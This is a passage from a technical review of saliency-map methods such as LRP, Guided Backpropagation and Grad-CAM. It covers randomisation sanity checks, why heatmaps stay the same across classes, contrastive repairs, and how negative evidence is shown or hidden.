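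$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} m_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl},$$

where $m$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region all nine positions are in the same state, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge the states differ and so does the derivative, which makes the edge visible whatever the filter. A user who sees the outline of a dog in a heatmap may therefore give the network credit for something that any filter would have shown.

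### The LRP variants and a coding error

Sixt and colleagues ran the test on VGG-16 with many more modified backpropagation methods. Z-plus, alpha2-beta1, PatternAttribution, Deconv and RectGrad all failed along with Guided Backpropagation, and their SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had been randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z-plus heatmap without changing its pattern. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared each new heatmap with an inverted copy of the original and reported the higher score.

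The matrix argument from the previous section predicts these failures for z-plus. Randomising the top layers doesn't affect the activations further down, so the matrices that divide relevance in the lower layers stay the same. Only the relevance entering those layers from above changes, as it does when the user picks a different class.

Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the original code that kept the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues have since published a correction withdrawing the claim that Guided Backpropagation is completely invariant to the weights. The method still ignores the higher layers, but randomising the lower ones distorts the heatmap. They add that the heatmap of a fully random network still looks very similar to the input image, and that their overall findings stand.

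### Early objections

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, objected that the original analysis had ignored the signs of the scores. The signs matter for LRP-0 because it multiplies the gradient by the image. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest are black (0), and we multiply the image separately by two independent random gradients drawn from a standard normal distribution. The expected correlation between the two signed heatmaps is zero. Between their absolute values it is about 0.58, because both heatmaps are zero on the black background. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the image, and it passed the test when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs.

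The result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images that each contained a digit and a shape. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape, and compared both with a random network. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and gave visibly different heatmaps for the random network. When an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, in which case similar heatmaps are weak evidence of a fault in the attribution method.

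### The reply from LRP's developers

The most detailed reply is *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), most of whom had worked on the original LRP paper. They first showed that faithfulness and randomisation tests favour different methods. Using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), they ran a faithfulness test that replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the softmax score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomisation test, the gradient methods did better than Guided Backpropagation and LRP.

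Binder and colleagues attribute part of this conflict to SSIM. For a patch at the same place in two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a term that compares the average scores by a term that compares how the scores vary within the patch. The second term is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $c$ is 0.01, a covariance of 0.8 makes this term 0.80, while a covariance of zero makes it 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, the expected score is lowest when the covariance is zero. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good scores may partly reflect noise rather than sensitivity to the weights.

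Binder and colleagues also argue that if the intact layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can respond to it either, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful heatmap should therefore give that pixel a score of zero in both cases. To demonstrate this, they kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomised everything above with five different sets of weights. They made heatmaps for three photographs with a composite rule (the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the dense layers). The outline of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick stood out both before and after randomisation, while a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant. A heatmap of the summed activations at layer 12, which doesn't involve any higher layers, showed a similar pattern.

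The argument covers only pixels that the lower layers ignore completely. Binder and colleagues extend it with a theorem about a neuron with random weights. The theorem compares two equally large groups of inputs, where activations in the first are at least ten times as large as those in the second. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group's contribution matches or exceeds it is at most about 3%. Regions with strong activations therefore tend to dominate the output even after randomisation. This advantage shrinks if the weaker group is larger. If it has a hundred times as many inputs as the stronger group, the same formula gives a bound of 25%, so a large, weakly active background could sometimes outweigh a small object.

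Skip connections are another reason heatmaps stay similar after randomisation. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input, so information can bypass a randomised layer. Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of ResNet-34 and compared all 1,000 logits before and after. The logits remained clearly correlated, and a faithful explanation should stay nearly the same when the output does. For a layer in the last block, they also separated the relevance that passed through the skip connection from the relevance that passed through the weights. The relevance through the skip connection hardly changed, while the relevance through the weights changed a great deal but was too weak to alter the overall heatmap.

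This experiment is convincing for a single random layer, but the original test mainly randomised layers cumulatively, from the one that computes the logits downwards. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that when this was done to ResNet-18 and VGG-16, accuracy fell to chance once the logit layer was randomised. Skip connections can preserve features inside a network randomised this way, but not its predictions.

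Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They object to using the similarity score to rank methods, and would keep the test only to check whether the explanation changes at all.

### Why the two-class result survives

The reply successfully challenges the use of randomisation tests to rank attribution methods. A lower SSIM after randomisation doesn't make the gradient a better explanation than LRP, and no one should choose a method on that basis. The reply is a much weaker objection to the evidence for class insensitivity.

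The rank-1 theorem doesn't use SSIM or random weights. The cat and dog heatmaps came from an ordinary trained network, so their similarity can't be an artefact of randomisation. Some similarity is reasonable, because both classes depend on the same lower layers, and pixels that don't affect those layers should be irrelevant to both. But LRP-0 uses the same lower layers, and its heatmaps change with the class.

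The point about noise applies to part of this evidence, since Sixt and colleagues also used SSIM to compare heatmaps for two logits. Noise may have made LRP-0 look more class-sensitive than it is, but it can't explain why the z-plus heatmaps were almost identical, because noise would have made them less alike.

LRP's good results in occlusion tests don't rule out class insensitivity either. A test that uses only the predicted class cannot detect it, however many images the test includes. Any attribution method could be altered to always return the heatmap for the predicted class, whatever class the user requests. The altered method would be completely insensitive to the requested class, yet it would get exactly the same score as the original on such a test.

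A faithfulness test could detect class insensitivity if it used two classes in the same image. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, covering the patches that the dog heatmap ranks highest should lower the dog logit more than the cat logit, and covering the patches that the cat heatmap ranks highest should do the opposite. Two identical heatmaps could not pass both checks, because the same patches would be covered each time.

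ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from the images and trains a new network on what is left, so that no network is tested on images unlike any it has seen. Even with this retraining, ROAR doesn't show whether a method ignores the later layers. Sixt and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally badly on it, both worse than a random heatmap, although of the two only Guided Backpropagation ignores the later layers.

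### Revised randomisation tests

Binder and colleagues suggested randomising from the bottom up, which destroys the strong activations in the lower layers first. Hedström and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that reply, tried this and found that SSIM fell faster for every method than in the original order. Z-plus and Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected before, changed noticeably.

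This is a fairer test of whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all, but it can't rule out that z-plus ignores the upper layers. Randomising the first layer changes the features that every later layer receives, and the matrices nearest the pixels largely determine the z-plus pattern. A method that used only the lower half of a network would also pass.

Hedström and colleagues proposed two other changes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise by averaging each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing heatmaps. This raised the SSIM of the gradient methods considerably and hardly affected z-plus or Guided Backpropagation, as Binder and colleagues would have predicted. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise removed by averaging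 accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

Efficient MPRT abandons SSIM. It sorts the scores in a heatmap into 100 bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after all layers have become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}.$$

A trained network should produce a more orderly heatmap than a random one, so a larger increase in entropy counts as better. This measure reversed part of the original ranking and put Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. No method was consistently best, and in some settings epsilon-LRP, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM (a method that uses the last convolutional layer) ranked slightly below random scores. The histogram also omits pixel positions, so the entropy would stay the same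 if the same scores moved from the cat to the dog.

The heatmaps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test. They also checked the tests' reliability by adding small and large disturbances to the images and weights. The revised versions usually scored higher than the original on a scale from 0 to 1, but all scores were between about 0.52 and 0.74, and many differences were small.

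### Comparing paths instead of pixels

*Playing the Network Backward* shifts the comparison from the heatmap to the calculation behind it. It describes the backward pass as a two-player game whose moves trace paths from the output to the inputs. One version of the game reproduces the gradient and another reproduces the alpha-beta rules. In both, the network and image determine a probability for each path, and the heatmap combines the paths that end at each pixel. The distance between two such distributions $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$ is

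$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}},$$

where $\zeta$ runs over all paths. This is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no path in common. One backward pass is enough to compute it.

Two networks can produce the same heatmap through entirely different paths. Suppose one network sends half its relevance through hidden neuron 1 to pixel 1, and half through neuron 2 to pixel 2. The other sends half through neuron 2 to pixel 1, and half through neuron 1 to pixel 2. Both heatmaps are (0.5, 0.5), but the networks share no paths, so $H = 1$.

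In the experiments, the path distance rose as soon as the top layer was randomised and levelled off near the value for two fully random networks. The heatmaps kept more of their structure. After full randomisation of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the alpha2-beta1 heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals (ignoring its sign), the highest of any method. For epsilon-LRP on VGG-16, it was 0.341. Across images, the path distance was almost unrelated to heatmap similarity.

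The backward calculation therefore does depend on the learned weights, but some of that dependence disappears when the paths are summed into pixels. The paper itself says that "the map-level failure stands". A large path distance is also easy to obtain, because each path includes the neurons it passes near the output. If two networks differ only in their top layer, the distance depends only on that layer and stays the same however many identical layers follow. Under z-plus, those layers can remove nearly all of the difference from the heatmap. Likewise, the paths for "cat" and "dog" could be far apart while the user sees the same heatmap for both.

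## How far can class insensitivity be repaired?

Several repairs for class insensitivity predate the proof that explains it. The early ones change the propagation rules or subtract one class's heatmap from another's. More recently, researchers have questioned whether a single logit is the right thing to explain.

### Different rules in different layers

*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) described a composite rule that many LRP users had already adopted. It uses LRP-0, or epsilon with a very small constant, in the dense layers, and alpha-beta with $\alpha = 1$ or $2$ in the convolutional layers. Many users also apply the flat rule at the pixels, where it splits relevance equally. The signed shares near the output keep the explanations for different classes distinct, and alpha-beta avoids the noise that LRP-0 produces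 in deep networks.

To test this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues used photographs in which annotators had drawn a box around each object. They first confirmed that covering the object lowered its logit more than covering the background did. They then measured $\mu$, the fraction of positive relevance inside the box for the class being explained. A second measure, $\mu_w$, multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of image area to box area, which gives small objects more weight.

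| Rule | $\mu$, Pascal VOC | $\mu_w$, Pascal VOC | $\mu$, ImageNet | $\mu_w$, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composite, alpha2-beta1 and flat | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| Composite, z-plus | 0.539 | 2.664 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| Z-plus in every layer | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
| Uniform heatmap | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

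Using z-plus in every layer did worst of all the rules on Pascal VOC, where photographs often contain objects of several classes. On ImageNet, where each photograph has one labelled class, it beat LRP-0 and did about as well as the z-plus composite on the unweighted measure. One would expect this difference if z-plus marks every object regardless of the class. But the networks also differed. The VOC results come from CaffeNet, which is shallower than the VGG-16 used for ImageNet, so LRP-0 is less affected by noise.

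They also applied the flat rule to all convolutional and pooling layers of VGG-16, so those layers' weights had no influence on the heatmap. The heatmap was coarse but still separated a cat from a dog in the same photograph, so the dense layers had already determined which region belonged to which class.

This fits what Sixt and colleagues saw on VGG-16, where the class could rescale regions but not change the detail within them. Suppose that z-plus has fully converged at each position $p$ of the grid where the convolutional layers end. All relevance that enters at $p$ then produces the same pixel pattern $u_p$, and the heatmap for class $c$ is

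$$R^{(c)} = \sum_p s_p^{(c)}\, u_p.$$

The class affects only the strengths $s_p^{(c)}$. VGG-16 has a 7×7 grid at this point, so the choice of class sets 49 numbers in a heatmap of about 50,000 pixels. These are enough to show that the dog supports "dog" and the cat supports "cat", but not that the score for one cat breed depends on the ears and the score for another on the fur if both features lie within the same region.

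The ResNet-50 heatmaps of Sixt and colleagues lost even the differences between regions, which is hard to reconcile with the good grid-test results that Rao and colleagues obtained with a similar rule on ResNet152. One possible reason is the averaging step below the dense layer. Gu and colleagues split relevance evenly across positions at such steps, which discards information about where a feature occurred. LRP-0 would split it in proportion to activation, so if a channel responds only to the zebra, its relevance would go only to the zebra.

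*Playing the Network Backward* reports that LRP with the gamma rule was among the best methods on ResNet-50 at placing the heatmap's maximum on the object, after all heatmaps were averaged over 16×16-pixel squares. But the heatmaps in that test are computed for a class that is present in the image, so a heatmap that ignored the class could also do well.

Restoring class-specific detail would require stronger negative shares in the lower layers. Sixt and colleagues suggest passing back negative relevance as DeepLIFT does. Using LRP-0 in those layers would bring back the noise that composite rules were meant to remove.

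### Subtracting one heatmap from another

Gu and colleagues kept z-plus and made a second heatmap for everything that is not the target class. Contrastive LRP subtracts it from the first and sets negative results to zero:

$$R_{\mathrm{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\mathrm{dual}}).$$

The second heatmap, $R_{\mathrm{dual}}$, has two versions. CLRP1 spreads the target's logit evenly over all the other classes before the backward pass. CLRP2 starts from the target class but reverses the sign of its weights in the last layer, so that relevance goes to the neurons that had lowered the target's logit.

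Contrastive Excitation Backprop does the subtraction at the top of the network. It starts the backward pass with

$$(Z^+ - N^+)\,m_k,$$

where $Z^+$ is the z-plus matrix of the last layer, $N^+$ is the same matrix computed with reversed weights, and $m_k$ selects class $k$. Below that layer, z-plus multiplies by matrices that don't depend on the class, so it makes no difference whether one subtracts before or after those multiplications. If the lower layers use the same rules, CLRP2 and contrastive Excitation Backprop are the same calculation, apart from the overall scale and the removal of negative values.

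In the earlier two-neuron example, the heatmaps after four layers with the matrix $P$ were (0.5749, 0.4251) for class A and (0.5668, 0.4332) for class B. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.0081, −0.0081), which correctly shows that the first input favours A and the second favours B. But each value is less than 1% of the original relevance, and the user can't see this once software has rescaled the difference for display.

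Subtracting one class's heatmap from the other's works only if both have the same total. If the logits of A and B are 12 and 8, the unscaled heatmaps are about (6.90, 5.10) and (4.53, 3.47), and their difference is (2.36, 1.64). Both inputs seem to favour A because part of the shared pattern remains. Gu and colleagues avoid this by starting both backward passes with the same score.

Subtracting one heatmap from another can't restore what the backward pass has already removed. In this small example, every difference between two classes with equal totals is a multiple of (1, −1), so the choice of classes can change only the size and sign of the difference. In a large network, the difference can take more patterns. Since convolutions mix distant positions slowly, it is likely to show more about which region favours a class than about details within the region. If the heatmaps have converged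 to within the computer's numerical precision, the difference is rounding error.

The results of Gu and colleagues are consistent with this. In photographs of zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP marked both animals for either class, while both contrastive versions marked only the one that matched the class. Gu and colleagues also made heatmaps for eight neurons in VGG16's first dense layer, using a picture of a toyshop. The heatmaps from ordinary LRP were nearly identical, but CLRP2 linked different neurons to different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda.

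The gains were less clear when Gu and colleagues covered the highest-scoring spot in each ImageNet image with a 9×9 patch. On AlexNet, the correct class's activation fell by an average of 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 for CLRP1. On VGG16, the falls were 0.371 and 0.384, both smaller than the 0.448 for Guided Backpropagation. This test can't establish class sensitivity because it measures only the correct class's activation. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that similar classes still get similar heatmaps.

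Subtraction does not remove the convergence, so Sixt and colleagues expect contrastive Excitation Backprop to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more dense layers. Even so, a small difference can be enough for a coarse judgment about which of two objects supports a class.

Contrast is also useful outside LRP. *CASE* (2025) modifies Grad-CAM by comparing the activations that matter for the predicted class with those that matter for a rival class. It also proposes testing class sensitivity by measuring how much the highest-scoring features of two classes overlap on the same image.

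### When the logit is not specific to the class

Even a perfect backward pass can produce similar heatmaps for different classes, because a logit may contain evidence that supports every class. Suppose two networks receive the same photograph of a cat and a dog on grass. The table gives the exact contributions of the cat, the dog and the grass, in that order, to each logit.

| Class | Contributions, network 1 | Logit | Contributions, network 2 | Logit | Probability in both |
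| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | (3, 0, 5) | 8 | 70.5% |
| Dog | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | (0, 2, 5) | 7 | 25.9% |
| Car | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 3.5% |

In the second network, the grass adds 5 to every logit. Shrikumar and colleagues noted that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yet the network's heatmaps for "cat", "dog" and "car" all put most of their relevance on grass. These heatmaps correctly explain the logits, but they don't explain why the network prefers "cat".

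In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) constructed this situation in an image classifier by giving one frozen network two final layers. The layers differed only by a vector $\Delta w$ added to every class's weights. This changes each logit by the same amount, $\Delta w^\top a$, where $a$ is the network's representation of the image, so the two versions made identical predictions. But LRP scored 65.7% with one and 11.9% with the other on the grid test, where a uniform heatmap scores 25%.

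Training may not produce such an extreme shift. With cross-entropy, the usual training objective, the final layer's gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent does not change the sum of the class weight vectors. But evidence shared by only some classes can still accumulate. For example, fur may raise the logits of hundreds of mammal classes at once, and it will then appear in the heatmap for each of them.

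Subtracting the dog's contributions from the cat's gives (3, −2, 0) in both networks, which removes the grass. Here this requires the raw contributions. If we first scale the dog's heatmap in network 2 to the cat's total of 8, the result is about (3, −2.29, −0.71), and the grass seems to count against "cat". Scaling to equal totals helps to remove the shared pattern that z-plus creates, but it prevents shared evidence in the logits from cancelling exactly, so a single subtraction can't be relied on to correct both problems.

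Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a similar result for maps computed at the last convolutional layer. They start from HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its gradient and adds up the channels. With a linear final layer that has no bias, the values in the map $A_k$ for class $k$ sum to that class's logit. One can add any fixed map $M$ to the maps of all classes without changing the probabilities. Their alternative, ContrastiveCAM, uses the differences $A_k - A_{k'}$, from which $M$ cancels. These differences are enough to calculate the probability of class $k$:

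$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} \exp\left(-\sum_{i,j}(A_k - A_{k'})_{ij}\right)}.$$

In the example, the cat's logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 3, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}+e^{-3}) = 0.705$, as in the table. ContrastiveCAM avoids the convergence problem because it doesn't pass relevance through the convolutional layers, but its maps are only as fine as the last layer's grid.

Explaining the probability would remove the shift too, but softmax is nearly flat when a network is confident, so its gradients are very small. If "cat" had a probability of 99.99%, the derivative of that probability with respect to the "cat" logit would be about 0.0001. This is one reason most methods explain logits.

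The same choice arises with language models, with tokens in place of classes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to explain why a model preferred one token to another, such as a comma to the word "and". In this comparison, AttnLRP and another version of LRP identified the relevant constraint in the prompt better than the gradient did. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains single logits and acknowledges that it therefore misses some attention heads that suppress an answer.

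Gairola and colleagues instead retrain the final layer with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss now penalises raising every logit together, because that makes the wrong classes look more likely. The retrained layers gave better-localised heatmaps for many attribution methods and kinds of pretraining. This is useful to someone building a classifier, but the new heatmaps don't explain the decisions of the original model, which had a different final layer.

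### Making classes compete for each pixel

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that explaining single logits is a main reason why heatmaps look unspecific. Their solution compares the heatmaps of several classes pixel by pixel. The first version of the work, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, describes three steps. An existing attribution method first produces a heatmap $H_c$ for each class in a chosen set $K$. A softmax over the classes then gives each class a weight at every pixel:

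$$M_c(i,j) = \frac{e^{H_c(i,j)/0.1}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{H_k(i,j)/0.1}}.$$

Finally, the method multiplies each heatmap by these weights and removes every pixel whose weight does not exceed an equal share by at least 0.01.

Unlike subtraction, this can keep features that several classes share. If a pixel's scores for four classes are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the first two classes each get a weight of about 0.497, well above the equal share of 0.25, so the pixel stays in both heatmaps. Subtracting one of those heatmaps from the other would remove it.

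The result depends on the set $K$. A user can choose the classes, take the most probable ones together with the least probable, or compare only the most and least probable. A doctor distinguishing two subtypes of a disease would probably choose those two, since comparing one of them with an unrelated class might leave in the features the subtypes share.

The first version tested five methods on 12,500 grids of four ImageNet pictures. On ResNet-50, the share of attribution in the correct quarter rose from 0.35 to 0.89 for Guided Backpropagation and from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM. LRP was not among the five, but the share for gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks, rose from 0.40 to 0.56. The later version covers 18 attribution methods and seven architectures and reports up to twofold improvements.

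The grid test favours this approach, because the competing classes were the four in the grid. In MS-COCO photographs, where the competing classes were again those in the picture, the average gain was only 0.04. In a test that restored pixels in order of importance, the score for Guided Backpropagation on ResNet-50 rose from 0.63 to 0.65, but the score for Grad-CAM on a vision transformer fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

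The large gain for Guided Backpropagation also doesn't show that the logit was its main problem, because its backward pass removes much of the class information and the competition can magnify whatever small differences remain. If a pixel scores 0.505 for one class and 0.500 for another, and only these two compete, the weights are about 0.512 and 0.488. The pixel stays in the first heatmap and disappears from the second. The two heatmaps can thus cover different regions even though the original scores differ by only 1%. The detail inside each region still comes from the original heatmap, so it may not be specific to the class.

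### Telling the two problems apart

Recent measurements on video classifiers help to show whether heatmaps are insensitive to class because the backward pass loses class information or because the logit was never specific to the class. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) studies VideoMamba, which processes video with a recurrent calculation instead of attention. It compares its own method, also called READ, with several others, including MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this type of network. The table gives the average correlation between the heatmaps for the predicted class and another class, on clips of people handling objects.

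| Method | Runner-up class | Random class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer-CAM | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MambaLRP | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| READ | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | Not reported |

Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, gives similar heatmaps whichever class is compared. MambaLRP gives similar heatmaps only when the comparison is with the runner-up, which suggests that its backward pass keeps the class information and that the two most likely classes share evidence. The runner-up comparison was tested on only this video collection and one size of network. For random classes, the results were similar on two other collections and with networks of different sizes, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.02 for MambaLRP and from 0.70 to 0.77 for Layer-CAM.

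The values near zero could also come from averaging correlations near +1 and −1. LRP starts from the logit, and an unlikely class may have a negative one, which can invert the whole heatmap. Absolute correlations would rule out such cancellation, but Trędowicz and colleagues report signed ones.

The most class-sensitive method was again not the most faithful. In a test that restored and removed parts of these clips in order of relevance, MambaLRP scored 0.474 and Integrated Gradients 0.217.

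A user can often locate the problem in a particular network without a new method. If the final layer is linear, its contributions $a_j w_{jk}$ to each logit are exact. If these contributions are already similar for two classes, similar heatmaps are justified, and the user should explain the difference between the logits. If the contributions differ but the pixel heatmaps don't, propagation through the layers in between has removed the difference.

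| Repair | Class information lost in the backward pass | Evidence shared between logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composite rule | Preserves differences between regions in some networks | No effect |
| Contrastive LRP and contrastive Excitation Backprop | Reveal differences that survived | Reduce it, but not exactly |
| Competition between classes | Magnifies differences that survived | Reduces it, depending on the classes chosen |
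| Difference between two logits | No effect | Removes it for that pair |
| Retraining with binary cross-entropy | No effect | Reduces it, but changes the model |

These repairs can be combined. Explaining the difference between two logits with LRP-0 in every layer avoids both problems, but the result is as noisy as gradient times input, which did little better than chance at locating objects in the pixel-level grid test. Applying a composite rule to the same difference gives a cleaner heatmap, but in a network like VGG-16 it is reliable only for comparing regions, not the details within them.

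## When do heatmaps hide evidence against a class?

Negative evidence is a feature in the input that lowers the score of the explained class, as a dog-like snout might for "cat". Of the LRP rules, only z-plus can't show such evidence. LRP-0, the epsilon and gamma rules, and alpha-beta with $\beta$ above zero all produce negative relevance.

Z-plus never creates negative relevance, but it can pass on negative relevance from the layer above. The common composite rule, which uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and z-plus below them, therefore still produces some blue (negative) areas. If z-plus starts from a negative logit, the whole heatmap is misleadingly blue. For example, if two inputs contribute +3 and −4 to a logit of −1, LRP-0 assigns them +3 and −4, but z-plus assigns −1 to the input that raised the logit and 0 to the input that lowered it.

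Besides the rule, two other choices can remove negative evidence: how the software displays the scores, and which output the user decides to explain.

### Display and target

Many programs take the absolute value of each score, which makes evidence against a class look like support. Others set negative scores to zero, so the same evidence looks irrelevant. Layer-CAM and contrastive LRP both set negative scores to zero in the last step of their formulas.

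Researchers sometimes keep or remove a heatmap's signs depending on which version scores better. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) compared attribution methods on VGG16 and ResNet18. For several methods, they used a small validation set to decide whether to take absolute values, keeping whichever version was better at locating objects or at identifying pixels whose removal lowered the logit. As a result, their tables use signed LRP-gamma heatmaps for VGG16 and unsigned ones for ResNet18.

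Signs also matter when software combines several scores into one, as it usually does for a pixel's three colour values. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) gives an example with two positions in a hidden layer, each with two channels. The first position has scores of 1 and −1, and the second has 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the signed scores ranks the second position higher (0.8 to 0), but adding the absolute values (2 to 0.8) or only the positive scores (1 to 0.8) ranks the first higher.

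The choice of target can hide negative evidence even if the rule and the display are sound. In the earlier example of a cat and a dog on grass, the dog made "cat" less probable only by raising the "dog" logit, so a correct heatmap for the "cat" logit gives the dog a score of zero.

### What a negative score means

When negative relevance does survive, it can be hard to interpret. Suppose a hidden neuron responds to dogs and has a weight of −0.5 to the "cat" logit. A snout in the photograph contributes +3 to this neuron and whiskers contribute −1, so its activation is 2 and it lowers the "cat" logit by 1. LRP-0 gives the neuron a relevance of −1, which it divides as follows:

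$$R_{\text{snout}} = \frac{3}{2}\times(-1) = -1.5, \qquad R_{\text{whiskers}} = \frac{-1}{2}\times(-1) = +0.5.$$

This neuron doesn't detect cats, and the whiskers get a positive score only because they reduce its activation, which raises the "cat" logit. The score is correct, because without the whiskers the neuron's activation would be 3 and the "cat" logit would be 0.5 lower. But a user who sees red on the whiskers can't tell whether the network treats them as evidence for a cat or as evidence against a dog.

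The snout's score is less accurate. Without the snout, the neuron's input would be −1 and the ReLU would output 0, so the "cat" logit would rise by 1, not 1.5.

Other rules divide the same relevance of −1 differently:

| Rule applied to the dog neuron | Snout | Whiskers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Gamma, with $\gamma = 1$ | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | −2 | +1 |
| Z-plus | −1 | 0 |

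The last row shows a composite rule that uses LRP-0 at the logit and z-plus in the layers below. Its result is the easiest to read because blue marks a feature that activates a neuron that counts against the class, but it hides the whiskers' effect. If z-plus were also used at the logit, the dog neuron would receive no relevance, so both features would score zero.

In a deep network, the sign of a contribution can change at every layer, and a pixel's final score is the sum of contributions along many paths. A score near zero may therefore mean that the pixel had no effect, or that it had strong positive and negative effects that cancelled out.

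### Why users drop the sign

Users also drop the sign because signed heatmaps are often a confusing mixture of red and blue. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) traced this to the alpha-beta rule, which divides both positive and negative relevance in proportion to the size of the contributions, so a strongly active input gets most of both. If one input is nine times as active as another and all weights are equal in size, the more active input receives 90% of the positive relevance from one neuron and 90% of the negative relevance from another. When the two amounts are equal, they cancel, and the most influential input scores zero.

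Nam and colleagues computed the positive and negative parts of the relevance separately for a photograph of a dog, and both parts marked the dog. Combining them with the alpha2-beta1 rule cancelled much of the relevance and left small red and blue spots side by side.

Another experiment set the lowest-scoring (blue) pixels in correctly classified ImageNet images to zero, 100 at a time, up to 4,000 pixels. Removing evidence against a class should not harm the prediction, yet accuracy fell quickly for the existing methods that produce negative scores. This doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, because altering pixels on an object can disrupt recognition regardless of what those pixels contributed. Recording the class's logit would be a better test, because it should rise when real counter-evidence is removed. Still, the result is a reason to check blue pixels before trusting them.

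The opposing amounts can also grow with depth. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derived limits for the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$. Let $P$ be the total positive relevance in a layer and $N$ the size of the total negative relevance. Their proof shows that the totals one layer down, $P'$ and $N'$, satisfy

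$$P' \le (1+\beta)P + \beta N, \qquad N' \le \beta P + (1+\beta)N.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a starting relevance of 1, the limits for $P$ and $N$ are 2 and 1 after one layer, 5 and 4 after two, 14 and 13 after three, and 41 and 40 after four. Conservation keeps the difference at 1. A heatmap whose scores add up to 1 could contain 41 units of support and 40 of opposition, and small errors in either would matter a lot.

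From these inequalities, the paper derives a bound on the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores in a network of $n$ layers:

$$\text{range} \le \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \beta = 0,\\ 2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} & \text{if } \beta > 0. \end{cases}$$

For $\beta = 1$ and four layers, the bound is 192, which is looser than the bound of 81 obtained by adding 41 and 40. Real heatmaps should stay well below both figures because positive and negative relevance partly cancel at each layer.

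Neither bound depends on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient does. The paper treats this as a strength of LRP because it limits how much a heatmap can vary when averaged over altered copies of an image. But the guarantee is useful mainly for $\beta = 0$, when there is no negative relevance. By the paper's formula, if the range is 1, 185 copies are enough to bring a pixel's average score within 0.1 of its expected value with 95% probability. If the range is 192, the same guarantee requires about 6.8 million copies.

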